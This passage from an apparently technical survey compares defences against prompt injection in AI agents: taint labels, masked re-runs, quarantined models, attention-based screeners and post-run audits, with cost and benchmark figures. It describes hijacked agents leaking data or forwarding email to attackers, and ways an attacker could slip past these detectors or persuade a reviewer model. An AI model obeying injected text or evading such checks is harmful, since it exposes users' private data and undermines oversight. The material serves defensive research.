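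Confidentiality labels work better against a corrupted answer. If an injection makes the quarantined model quote Ana's private notes in a reply to a stranger, the reply inherits the notes' secret label, so a strict policy blocks it. The same policy also blocks a harmless reply if the model read the notes before writing it. The notes may still leak if blocked messages appear in a log that the attacker can read.

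### What a second run can guarantee

If a system releases only the output of a run that never received the protected data, the guarantee covers both explicit and implicit flows. Like TIPNI, it doesn't cover whether the run finishes. The guarantee doesn't depend on tracking labels through branches. A run that never receives the bank balance behaves the same whatever the balance is, so the `rich` program can't defeat the guarantee.

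The drawback is that the released output can't use the hidden data at all, whereas variables let Ana's agent send a summary of her emails. The label search by Siddiqui and colleagues is more flexible, but its choice of label can leak information. Such a leak violates noninterference but not explicit secrecy.

Comparing a second run with the first gives no guarantee of this kind. Noninterference concerns the probabilities of all possible outputs, and Li and colleagues point out in *PACE* that a finite sample of runs can't conclusively show a violation. It can't prove that there is none either, so the emails may still have had an influence even if MELON finds no match. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* similarly points out that AttriGuard tests whether untrusted content caused a particular call but doesn't limit what an attacker can learn.

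Comparing a run with a masked re-run can still help when labels no longer distinguish legitimate calls from hijacked ones. In FIDES, this happens once the planner has inspected an email. If Ana's policy has to allow calls after that point, the comparison may stop some of the hijacked ones, although an attacker who knows about it can often avoid detection.

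## What each method costs in latency and tokens

Adding a masked re-run to FIDES might stop some of the calls that can't be judged from its labels alone, but the agent would make another model call after every tool result. Plain taint tracking needs no extra model calls, because ordinary code joins the labels. *Flowsh* (2026), for example, describes a command-line shell for agents that joins the labels of the agent's context, the command's arguments, the files it reads and the network addresses it contacts. But the resulting label covers everything the shell has read, whether or not it mattered.

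Multi-execution and variable-based tracking are more precise but usually need more model calls. The extra calls raise the price, which depends on total computation, and may also make the user wait longer. Price and latency can rise by very different amounts. For example, if two calls run at the same time, the user pays for both but waits only for the slower one.

### Calls in total and calls in sequence

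Suppose an unprotected agent makes s model calls for a task, and each call after the first follows a tool result. Let n be the number of labelled inputs that a system tests separately, r the number of times it performs each additional run, and q the number of questions it sends to a quarantined model. If all the labelled inputs arrive with the first tool result, the costs are:

| Method | Total model calls | Calls in sequence |
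|---|---|---|
| No protection | s | s |
| Masked re-run after each tool result | s + r(s − 1) | s |
| Leaving out each input in turn | s + rn(s − 1) | s |
| Variables with a quarantined model | s + 2q | s + 2q |
| Plan written in advance | 1 + q | 1 + q |

Re-runs of the same step can happen in parallel with the original because none depends on another's output. A quarantined query normally adds two calls in sequence, one for the planner to request it and one for the quarantined model to answer it. Any step that uses the answer has to wait for both. Independent queries, such as separate summaries of three emails, can run in parallel, so the last two rows give the longest possible sequence. The last row also assumes that the program works the first time and produces the reply to the user itself.

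Repeated runs use extra tokens even when they add no latency. The worked example for MELON's proof used 100 masked re-runs per step, which would bring a three-call task to 203 calls. Leave-one-out tests also use many tokens on long tasks, because each new tool result is another input to test at every later step. An agent that makes 20 calls and receives one labelled result after each of the first 19 would need 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 additional runs, while one masked re-run per step would add 19.

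Parallel runs still add some latency, because the agent has to wait for the slowest one. If each call has an independent 10% chance of being unusually slow, a step with four parallel calls has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of being slow.

Some leave-one-out tests score the original output instead of generating a new one. They have to wait for that output, but scoring it is relatively quick because the model processes all its tokens at once. *CausalArmor* describes a system that scores all the shortened contexts in one batch on a separate proxy model, so the number of sequential rounds per decision doesn't grow with the number of inputs. If the batch exceeds the GPU's memory, the system splits it into smaller batches that run one after another, but this should happen only in extreme cases, such as runs with more than 200 tool calls. Cleaning any text that a test flags as suspicious takes additional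 time.

### Counting the calls for Ana's summary

An unprotected agent makes three model calls to handle Ana's request to summarise three emails and send the summary to Ben: one to read the emails, one to write and send the summary, and one to tell her it has finished. The table applies the formulas to this task with one run of each kind and one quarantined query. It assumes the emails are harmless and the models make no mistakes.

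To count input tokens, we assume that the instructions, Ana's request and the tool descriptions total 1,000 tokens, and that each email adds another 1,000. Everything else is short enough to ignore.

| Method | Model calls | Calls in sequence | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 3 | 9,000 |
| Masked re-run after each tool result | 5 | 3 | 17,000 |
| Leaving out each email in turn | 9 | 3 | 27,000 |
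| Variables with one quarantined query | 5 | 5 | 7,000 |
| Plan written in advance | 2 | 2 | 4,000 |

Masked re-runs and variables both need five calls, but with variables the calls run one after another, and Ana waits for all five. She also pays for fewer tokens with variables, because the planner's later calls don't include the emails. If the fixed text has F tokens and the hidden text has L, the unprotected agent reads 3F + 2L tokens and the variable-based agent reads 4F + L. Variables save input tokens over the unprotected agent on this task only if the emails are longer than the instructions. With emails of 100 tokens each, the variable-based agent would read 4,300 tokens and the unprotected one 3,600.

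The published algorithms mostly match these counts, with some differences:

- MELON: the algorithm by Zhu and colleagues starts a masked re-run after every tool result, including the confirmation that the message was sent. The original run then only writes its final reply, so there is no tool call to compare. A version that waited to see whether the original run requested a tool could skip this re-run and make four calls, but all four would be in sequence. Comparing tool calls also requires an embedding model, though in this harmless run there is nothing in the cache to compare.
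- AgentSentry: its four replays don't mean four additional calls. The original replay can reuse the agent's own call, and the two replays on cleaned results are unnecessary if there is nothing to delete. That leaves one probe after each tool result, for a total of five calls. If an email contained an injection, the two cleaned replays would bring the total to seven, provided the agent could reuse the message to Ben from one of them.
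- AttriGuard: He and colleagues replay only steps that request a tool, so they skip the final reply but replay the request to read the emails. The system also has to rewrite the emails in two stages, and a judge model has to compare the summaries if their wording differs. If each stage is a separate call, the total is eight.
- FIDES: in the plan that Costa and colleagues give for this task, the planner is called four times and the quarantined model once. Forwarding the emails without a summary needs only three calls, the same as without protection. Inspecting the emails takes four, one fewer than a quarantined query, but makes the planner's context untrusted.

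A plan written in advance needs the fewest calls because the planner specifies every step at once instead of responding after each tool result. This advantage disappears if the program fails, because each repair requires at least one more planner call and the new program may repeat quarantined queries that had already succeeded.

### What prompt caching saves

Model providers can reduce the computation needed for repeated text by storing the model's internal state after it processes a prompt. If a later prompt starts with the same tokens, the model can reuse the stored state for them. It must process everything from the first different token onward, because the state at each token depends on all the tokens before it.

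The position of a removed email therefore matters. Suppose the model has already processed the instructions and Ana's three emails in order:

| Prompt | Tokens reused | Tokens to process again |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first email | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Without the second email | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Without the third email | 3,000 | 0 |

Caching covers 6,000 of the 9,000 input tokens in these runs. With more emails of equal length, it covers about half of the email tokens in the shortened prompts. The other half can be substantial, because the number of email tokens grows with the square of the number of emails. The original run has to process the emails before the other runs can reuse its work, so starting all the runs at the same moment would lose much of the saving.

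Zhu and colleagues suggest caching for MELON because the masked re-run contains much of the same text as the original. They didn't measure the benefit, and ordinary prompt caching would probably help less than this overlap suggests, because MELON replaces the user's request, which comes before the emails that both prompts share. A masked re-run could still reuse work from the previous one if the system appends new tool results to the file.

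AttriGuard is better suited to caching because it keeps the user's request and changes only the tool results. It also stores the rewritten results, so it rewrites each one only once. In variable-based systems, new text is added to the end of the planner's conversation, which is the best case for caching. A quarantined query usually starts a new prompt, so only its fixed instructions can come from the cache.

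Caching doesn't reduce the number of output tokens. Models generate these one at a time, so a long answer can take much longer to generate than a long prompt takes to process, and each additional run that generates an answer still adds this work.

### Measured overheads

The counts for Ana's task assume ideal runs, whereas measured latency and token use also reflect failed plans, long instructions and slow servers. He and colleagues timed several defences on the same benchmark, as did Zhang, Xu and colleagues in their tests of AgentSentry. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives token counts for CaMeL, and Kim, Choi and Lee measured the time, tokens and price of PFI.

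Each multiple in the table compares a system with an undefended agent in the same test. "In" and "out" mean input and output tokens, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| System and source | Model | Benchmark | Time per task | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo, attacked | 11.5 → 16.6 s (1.4×) | 0.9× in, 1.2× out |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo, attacked | 14.2 → 29.5 s (2.1×) | 1.8× in, 2.2× out |
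| AttriGuard, He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo, attacked | 11.5 → 32.4 s (2.8×) | 1.1× in, 1.0× out |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo, attacked | 14.2 → 41.2 s (2.9×) | 2.0× in, 2.1× out |
| AttriGuard, Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | AgentDojo workspace, attacked | 26.4 → 53.2 s (2.0×) | — |
| AgentSentry, Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | AgentDojo workspace, attacked | 26.4 → 50.1 s (1.9×) | 2.0× in total |
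| | Qwen3-Max | AgentDojo, harmless | 17.1 → 38.0 s (2.2×) | 2.5× in total |
| CaMeL, He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo, attacked | 11.5 → 165.5 s (14.4×) | 10.6× in, 28.0× out |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo, attacked | 14.2 → 105.4 s (7.4×) | 3.9× in, 6.9× out |
| CaMeL, *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, median task | — | 2.8× in, 2.7× out |
| PFI, Kim, Choi and Lee | not named | AgentDojo, harmless | 5.5 → 8.9 s (1.6×) | 1.9× in total |
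| | not named | AgentBench shell tasks, harmless | 3.2 → 9.9 s (3.1×) | 3.5× in total |
| Label search, Siddiqui and colleagues | — | — | — | — |
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | — | — | — | — |
| ACE, Li and colleagues | — | — | — | — |

Zhu and colleagues estimate that MELON doubles the price of API calls, and argue that running the calls in parallel keeps the added latency small. The price estimate fits the results on Llama, where token counts roughly doubled. But the time doubled too, so parallel calls seem to have saved little time in that test.

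The call counts reported for AgentSentry can be used to check the formula for masked re-runs. On harmless tasks, the unprotected agent made an average of 4.49 model calls. One probe after each tool result would add 3.49 calls, for a total of 7.98, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured 8.04. Under attack, the formula gives 8.06 calls, but the measured average was 9.59. Replays on cleaned results probably account for most of the difference, since they run only when a probe finds something to delete.

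On the harmless tasks, token use rose by a larger percentage than the number of calls. Each additional call used about 1,980 tokens, compared with 1,040 for an average call by the unprotected agent. One likely reason is that the first call of a run, which has the shortest context, never needs a probe.

CaMeL's measured overhead is far higher than the ideal count of two calls would suggest. He et al. describe its latency as one to two orders of magnitude above that of an undefended agent, but they measured increases of 7 and 14 times. On Llama, latency grew almost in proportion to output tokens, so much of it probably came from writing code. Repairing failed programs would add more code, so these results don't show how fast a version without retries would be, such as the one Peters-Gill et al. tested.

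PFI added less time on AgentDojo than CaMeL did in the other tests, even though both send untrusted text to a separate model. Kim, Choi and Lee attribute PFI's extra tokens mainly to the untrusted agent, which has its own system prompt and returns its answers to the trusted agent. PFI raised the average cost per task from 1.6 to 3.0 cents on AgentDojo and from 0.8 to 2.9 cents on the shell tasks.

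The shell tasks had higher overhead because, when a query failed, the trusted agent tried more commands in case a file was missing or a permission was wrong. On AgentDojo, it stopped and reported the failure. Kim, Choi and Lee suggest letting the untrusted agent return one of a fixed set of error messages, so that the trusted agent can respond appropriately without reading untrusted text. They also propose adapting the software that serves the model to the agent's pattern of calls.

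### Why the figures don't give a ranking

Two of the systems have conflicting results from different sources. AttriGuard took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as the undefended agent in its developers' tests but 2.0 times as long in the AgentSentry tests. CaMeL's input tokens rose 2.8-fold with GPT-4o and 10.6-fold with Gemini. The tests used different models and counted tokens differently. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports the median across tasks and excludes the tokens used for tool descriptions. He et al. report averages and count only the main agent's tokens, so their token figures for AttriGuard exclude the rewriting and judge models, although the time measurements include them.

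Attacks also distort the baseline, because an undefended agent that obeys an injection uses time and tokens on the attacker's task. This makes a defence's overhead look smaller. He et al. give this as the reason AttriGuard barely increased the token count on Gemini, although it replays the agent's steps. Runs without attacks are a better guide to the overhead most users would see, since most emails contain no injection. In the AgentSentry tests, the relative increase in time was larger on harmless tasks than under attack.

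A defence can also look fast because it gives up. In the tests by He and colleagues, a classifier called PIGuard reduced the average time on Gemini from 11.5 to 6.7 seconds, but the agent completed only 11% of the user's tasks under that attack. MELON benefits in the same way when it stops a run after an alarm. Dividing the average time by the share of tasks completed gives the time spent per success:

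| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 s | 30 s |
| MELON | 75 s | 69 s |
| AttriGuard | 61 s | 90 s |
| CaMeL | 392 s | 266 s |

On Gemini, MELON is faster than AttriGuard per attempt but slower per completed task. On Llama, it is faster by both measures. The undefended agent's figures include runs in which it completed both Ana's task and the attacker's, so its lower times aren't a reason to leave out the defence.

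PFI's averages are even harder to compare with the others. Kim, Choi and Lee used geometric means, which give less weight to unusually slow tasks than ordinary averages do. Their AgentDojo tasks were partly rewritten, and the average time was lower because some runs ended early after a failed query.

### Are these methods too slow?

Kim, Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that both kinds of tracking are too slow for latency-sensitive agents, but they give no measurements to support this, and the results above only partly support it.

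CaMeL, as He and colleagues ran it, would be too slow for anyone waiting at a screen. AgentSentry's additional 21 seconds per harmless task would be a problem in a phone conversation, but not for an email summary prepared in the background. PFI added 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, which many users would accept. PFI and CaMeL differ so much that the choice between variables and multi-execution is a poor guide to how long a particular agent will take. That time depends more on the number of queries, the amount of text the models write and how the system handles failures. For masked re-runs, the operator could in principle avoid most of the waiting by paying for enough parallel capacity.

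Permission requests also add latency. In the PFI tests, an agent that asks before every tool call raised 4.1 alerts per AgentDojo task, while PFI raised 1.5. If a user takes ten seconds to answer each alert, the agent that always asks would add about 41 seconds per task and PFI would add 15. PFI's additional 3.5 seconds of model time would bring its total to 18.5 seconds, which is still less than half the delay of asking before every call. An agent that acts without asking would be faster than either.

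Speed may therefore not be the main reason developers haven't adopted these methods. Kim, Liu and colleagues found no information-flow control in any of the six open-source agents they examined, which were three coding agents (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three web agents (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern). The coding agents relied heavily on user approval for risky commands. The web agents mostly used filters, restrictions on which sites they could visit, and protection for passwords and other secrets.

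Two of the web agents use a simple form of variables for those secrets. Browser Use replaces them with placeholders before sending data to the model provider, and the user specifies which sites may receive each one. Skyvern does the same with one-time passwords and restores them only in the login form. The survey classifies this as credential management because neither agent tracks labels through the rest of a run. The substitution needs no additional model calls because ordinary code can put a password into a form without the model reading it. Forwarding Ana's emails unread takes little time and few tokens for the same reason.

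The survey covered literature up to October 2025 and the agent versions available at the time, so it doesn't include the experimental features in Microsoft's Agent Framework and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

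## The over-tainting that remains and ways to reduce it

Even in an agent that hides data in variables, labels build up when the planner has to read a value, when agents share what they have read, and when data stays in memory or files after a conversation ends.

After Ana's planner opens an untrusted email, starting a new conversation clears the taint label, but the agent loses all the information it gathered in the old one.

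An agent with a memory can carry the label into the new conversation. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. If the memory stores only the text, the forecast comes back without its label, so the policy check can't restrict its use. Storing the label too makes every conversation that retrieves the forecast secret, even if the forecast turns out to be irrelevant.

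### How labels spread between agents

Gregory and colleagues measured how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce this build-up, using a simulator with no language model. Each task consists of 20 tool calls, some of which need the output of others, and the simulator divides the calls at random among five agents. Some calls return sensitive data. An agent that receives this data keeps the sensitive label for the rest of the task, even if it only forwards the data.

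The experiment used 1,000 tasks and ten arrangements of agents. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours. In a star, all messages pass through an orchestrator, and in a hierarchy they pass through managers and a supervisor. Five more are random networks, and the tenth is an ideal network with exactly the direct links the task requires.

Suppose a payroll agent sends a figure to the agent that writes Ana's report. In a star topology, the orchestrator forwards the figure and takes on the payroll label, then passes that label to the calendar agent with its next message. In a mesh topology, the payroll agent contacts the report agent directly, so the calendar agent's label doesn't change.

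In the simulator, utility loss is the share of tool calls that either return sensitive data or run under a sensitive label. The avoidable part is the loss beyond that of the ideal network. With four sensitive calls, the avoidable loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh matched the ideal network. In a task of 20 calls, 5 points is one call. The four sensitive calls count as a 20% loss in any network, so rearranging the agents can't remove most of the loss.

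Networks with more direct links had lower total loss. Across the nine fixed networks, the rank correlation between total loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96, though this reflects only the networks' order, not how much each extra link helps. Adding agents also reduced total loss, but a mesh grows from 10 links with five agents to 190 with twenty, all of which need monitoring. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced total loss in every arrangement.

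Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparse random network as a compromise, because a network that includes each possible link with 30% probability has 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. However, the simulator redrew each network until it connected all the agents, and the one they tested had seven of the ten possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh.

A simulation like this can't show how many tasks real agents would complete. It counts a call as lost whenever the label is sensitive, even if a policy would allow the call. It also assumes that agents read everything they forward. An agent that forwards only a variable, as in multi-CaMeL, could avoid taking on the label, and the arrangement of agents would then matter less.

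### Labels on files and shell commands

Shell commands are harder to track than an email tool, because one command can start several programs that read and write many files. A tracker can't reliably predict these effects from the text of the command. The shell in *Flowsh* therefore tracks them while the command runs:

1. It starts the command in a sandbox with the label of the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the operating system records which files the command reads, and a proxy records what arrives over the network. The shell joins their labels to the command's label. Files that the command could have read but didn't add nothing.
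3. The proxy checks every outgoing request against the label so far and holds back any that the policy forbids.
4. File changes go into a temporary layer. When the command finishes, the shell applies the changes if the policy allows them. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject them all together.
5. The shell saves the label with each changed file, so a later command inherits it even in a new session.

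A command can convert a secret document to another format without the model reading it, just as a variable lets a planner forward an email without reading it. But each command has only one label, which covers all the programs it starts. If a script reads a secret configuration file and then counts the lines in a public log, the count and every file the script writes get a secret label. Label creep then continues through these files, because any command that reads one inherits its label.

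*Flowsh* reports tests of a tracking shell on Terminal-Bench, 17 office-style tasks and 19 prompt injection cases. It mainly compares the shell with a permissive sandbox that had to request approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. The shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on the office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. When nobody could approve actions, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after an injection.

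### Removing irrelevant context before the model answers

A system can also reduce over-tainting by estimating which parts of the context the model needs. Testing each part with a separate run is expensive, so Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, use a screener to make the estimate all at once:

1. The system divides the conversation into labelled regions, such as individual emails.
2. The screener selects the regions that the next step depends on.
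3. Ordinary code joins the labels of the selected regions.
4. The code removes every region whose label is not at or below this join.
5. The model writes the next step from what is left. If the policy forbids a tool call with the joined label, the system asks the user to confirm it.

For Ana's dentist appointment, the screener should select only her request. The emails then disappear from the context, and the appointment is booked with a trusted label. Her summary for Ben still needs confirmation, because it depends on the emails and RTBAS gives the whole call one label. For the summary, all the untrusted emails also stay in the context, including any with an injection, because they have the same label as the ones she needs.

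One of the two screeners is a second language model. The system puts numbered markers around the regions, and this judge model lists which regions matter.

The other screener uses attention, the operation through which a language model moves information between tokens. The agent first writes a draft so that the screener has an output to analyse, and a small open model reads the conversation and the draft. For each token in the conversation, the screener combines the attention it received with an estimate of how much that attention affected the draft. A trained network uses these scores to decide which regions of the context to keep; it was right 81% of the time on test data. The agent then writes the step again from the reduced context, so the method generates every step twice.

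Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security. As in the label search by Siddiqui and colleagues, removed text can't enter the new output, although the choice of what to remove can still reveal something about that text. A mistake can cause an unnecessary confirmation or remove information that the task needs.

In tests on 37 tasks involving private data, the judge model caused unnecessary confirmations in 8.1% of tasks and the attention screener in 16.2%, compared with 29.7% for a system that always asks. Each screener missed a necessary confirmation in 10.8% of tasks. 70% of the time, the judge model also identified exactly which kinds of private data a call used. The attention screener did so 57.3% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% from assuming that every call uses everything.

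On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, both versions stopped every attack that violated the policy. On harmless Slack tasks, the version with the attention screener completed only 33% and the version with the judge model only 22%, because many of these tasks require the agent to act on untrusted web pages. The average time on banking tasks rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with the attention screener and 9.7 with the judge model. Token use roughly doubled.

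### Measuring how a passage shifts the output

DAPLab's GIF, short for Geometric Information Flow, gives each passage a number instead of a yes or no. A language model first converts every token into a vector called an embedding. GIF measures how much the probabilities of the next output token would shift if the embeddings of one passage changed slightly:

1. Choose a passage, such as one sentence in an email, and an output token, such as part of a recipient's address.
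2. Imagine adding random noise U, with a small variance τ, to the embeddings of the passage while everything else stays fixed.
3. Define the flow as I(U; Y), the mutual information between the noise and the next token Y. This is zero if the token reveals nothing about the noise.
4. Replace the model with a simpler channel that behaves the same way for small changes, and calculate how much information that channel can carry.

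The result is

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

Here I is the identity matrix and J describes how the passage changes the model's internal state. W turns that state into a score for every possible token, and F describes how changes in the scores affect the probabilities. Calculating M in full takes too much compute for a large model, but its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is enough to rank passages by influence. GIF estimates the trace by sending a few random vectors through the model and back.

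DAPLab proved, and checked in Lean, that the measure is "locally sound", meaning that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The measure therefore doesn't undercount the flow from very small changes to this passage in this prompt. The theorem doesn't cover replacing the passage with different words, which is what an attacker would do. An email saying Thursday instead of Friday isn't a very small change.

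The difference matters most when the model is confident. With two possible tokens and small τ, the score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same change in the token scores has about 1/25 of the effect on the score. An email can fully determine a confident "yes" and still get a score near zero. Xu and colleagues prove in their Sightline paper that a passage can have an arbitrarily small score even though changing its content would reverse the answer.

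DAPLab tested how well the ranking separates runs that violated a security rule from runs that didn't, using the benchmarks' record of where the injected or private text was. Each percentage here is the chance that a violating run gets a higher score than a non-violating one, so guessing would give 50%. With the 50 highest-ranked tokens, GIF reached 91% on AgentDojo and 75% on AgentDAM, a benchmark for privacy leaks. The attention measure from RTBAS reached 84% and 57%.

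GIF can also find influence that a benchmark misses. In one run, an injection contained an instruction to forward an email to the attacker. The agent sent the attacker something else, so AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure, but GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injection.

### Calibrated estimates from a single reading

Sightline also estimates influence from the model's internal activity, but its designers start from a limitation of attention. They prove that, for small changes, information can reach the output of a standard transformer only through attention. They also prove that neither strong nor weak attention settles whether an input mattered. A model can attend heavily to a passage without using it, and a passage that it barely attends to can still decide the output. Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate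 real use:

1. An open model reads the recorded prompt and output together in one pass.
2. For each input, Sightline records how much attention it receives from the output, separately for each attention head. These heads are the parallel units that perform attention.
3. A logistic regression, trained on labelled examples, turns these measurements into a score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, Sightline treats the input as irrelevant and removes its label.

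"Calibrated" refers to how Sightline sets the threshold. Xu and colleagues took labelled examples from many families of software projects and drew from each family one input that had affected the output. If there are n families and α is the acceptable share of misses, the threshold is the k-th lowest score among these inputs, where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. For example, with 999 families and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth lowest score. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the examples, the probability that its score falls below this threshold is at most 1%.

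This guarantee holds on average, so the miss rate can be much higher for some kinds of cases. When Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline on one model to miss 5% of real influences, it missed 10.1% among the model's highest-confidence outputs.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for text that gets a low score, because that text no longer comes from the same distribution. Even without such a search, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of being missed, has a 63% chance of at least one miss.

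Xu and colleagues applied the same calibration to their own versions of the RTBAS attention screener and GIF. The table shows the share of unnecessary labels each method removed when the target rate of missed influences was 1% in ordinary programs and 5% in AgentDojo.

| Method | Ordinary programs | AgentDojo tool calls | Time relative to Sightline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 43.9–65.6% | 50.0% | 1× |
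| RTBAS attention screener | 14.7–29.4% | at most 15.7% | 1.5–2.8× |
| GIF | 0.6–12.1% | at most 15.7% | 7–14× |

GIF beat the RTBAS screener in DAPLab's tests but mostly did worse in this one. DAPLab used GIF to rank passages in attacks, whereas this test required a cut-off low enough that almost all real influence scores above it. Confident outputs push that cut-off close to zero, so GIF can remove very few labels.

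In ordinary programs, Sightline removes about half of the unnecessary labels, but this is only roughly 5% to 9% of all labels, because just 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. A group of three language models classified the inputs by whether they had mattered, so a "miss" is a disagreement with that classification.

In the AgentDojo test, a policy using Sightline's labels let through none of 34 attack calls (95% confidence interval 0% to 10.3%). Unlike RTBAS, Sightline keeps the original output when it removes a label, so a wrongly removed label would leave hijacked text marked as trusted.

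Reading a recorded call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, and recording attention while the model wrote added about 2% to the generation time. For commercial models that don't expose their attention, an open model can read the call instead with similar accuracy.

### An audit after the run

NeuroTaint, the system by Cai and colleagues, searches the log for the influence of untrusted data after the agent has finished. It links every tool call to the untrusted data that came before it, including data from earlier sessions. It then checks whether the call's arguments copy that data or resemble it in wording or meaning. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the untrusted data had been neutral.

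Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks and designed half of them so that untrusted data would influence a sensitive call. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. The flows it missed were mainly ones that the agent had paraphrased several times. It also raised an alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output only shared a topic with the untrusted data.

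The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit. Because it happens after the run, it adds no delay for the user, but it can't stop a message that the agent has already sent.

The baseline, which Cai and colleagues call FIDES, found only 108 of the 200 flows and raised 106 false alarms. The missed flows conflict with how FIDES works, because a conservative tracker shouldn't miss any if the source labels are correct and persist between sessions.

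The paper describes the baseline as a check of source labels, sink labels and known tool paths. The baseline raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It also missed 25 of 30 flows between sessions or agents, which the paper attributes to labels disappearing when a session ended. These results therefore measure a path-based check, not the conservative tracking of Costa and colleagues.

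A conservative tracker with saved labels should have found all 200 flows. It would probably also have flagged the 140 harmless scenarios that contain both untrusted data and a sensitive call, so at most 59% of its alarms would have been correct. For NeuroTaint, 92% of alarms were correct, but it missed 13 flows.

### Relaxing a label on purpose

Even an accurate label can block something Ana wants. She might ask the agent to send a private budget to a new accountant who isn't on the budget's list of readers. The budget is secret, so sending it requires declassification, just as acting on an untrusted to-do list requires endorsement. A fixed rule, a person or a model can make the exception.

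*Flowsh* describes robust declassification, a rule that allows data to reach someone who isn't on the list of readers, provided that nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Ana's request would succeed at the start of a conversation but not after the agent had read a stranger's email. The check is still deterministic because ordinary code applies the rule to the labels, but it now guarantees less. An attacker can't trigger the disclosure, but the model could still attach the wrong file by mistake. FIDES's endorsement of yes-or-no answers is also a fixed rule, and it lets an attacker control one bit.

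If a person makes the exception, the code still guarantees that no forbidden action happens without approval. Whether an approved action is safe depends on how carefully the person checks it. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Flowsh*, users approve about 93% of permission requests from Claude Code and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

The *Flowsh* shell helps users by showing them the actual file changes a command would make, so they don't have to guess its effects from the command itself. But they must accept or reject all of a command's changes at once, so a harmful one can go unnoticed in a long list.

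If a model can relax a label, the guarantee depends on that model's output and is no longer deterministic. DAPLab tested this design by giving a second model the one to three passages that most influenced a call and letting it allow or deny the call. The second model detected violations about as well as when it read the full log, or better, and used as little as 27% of the tokens. But in an attack, the most influential passage is likely the attacker's text, which could be written to persuade the second model too.

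Cai and colleagues tried a similar review of the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight of the 187 real flows. GPT-4.1 mini dismissed the false alarms too, but also 61 real flows.
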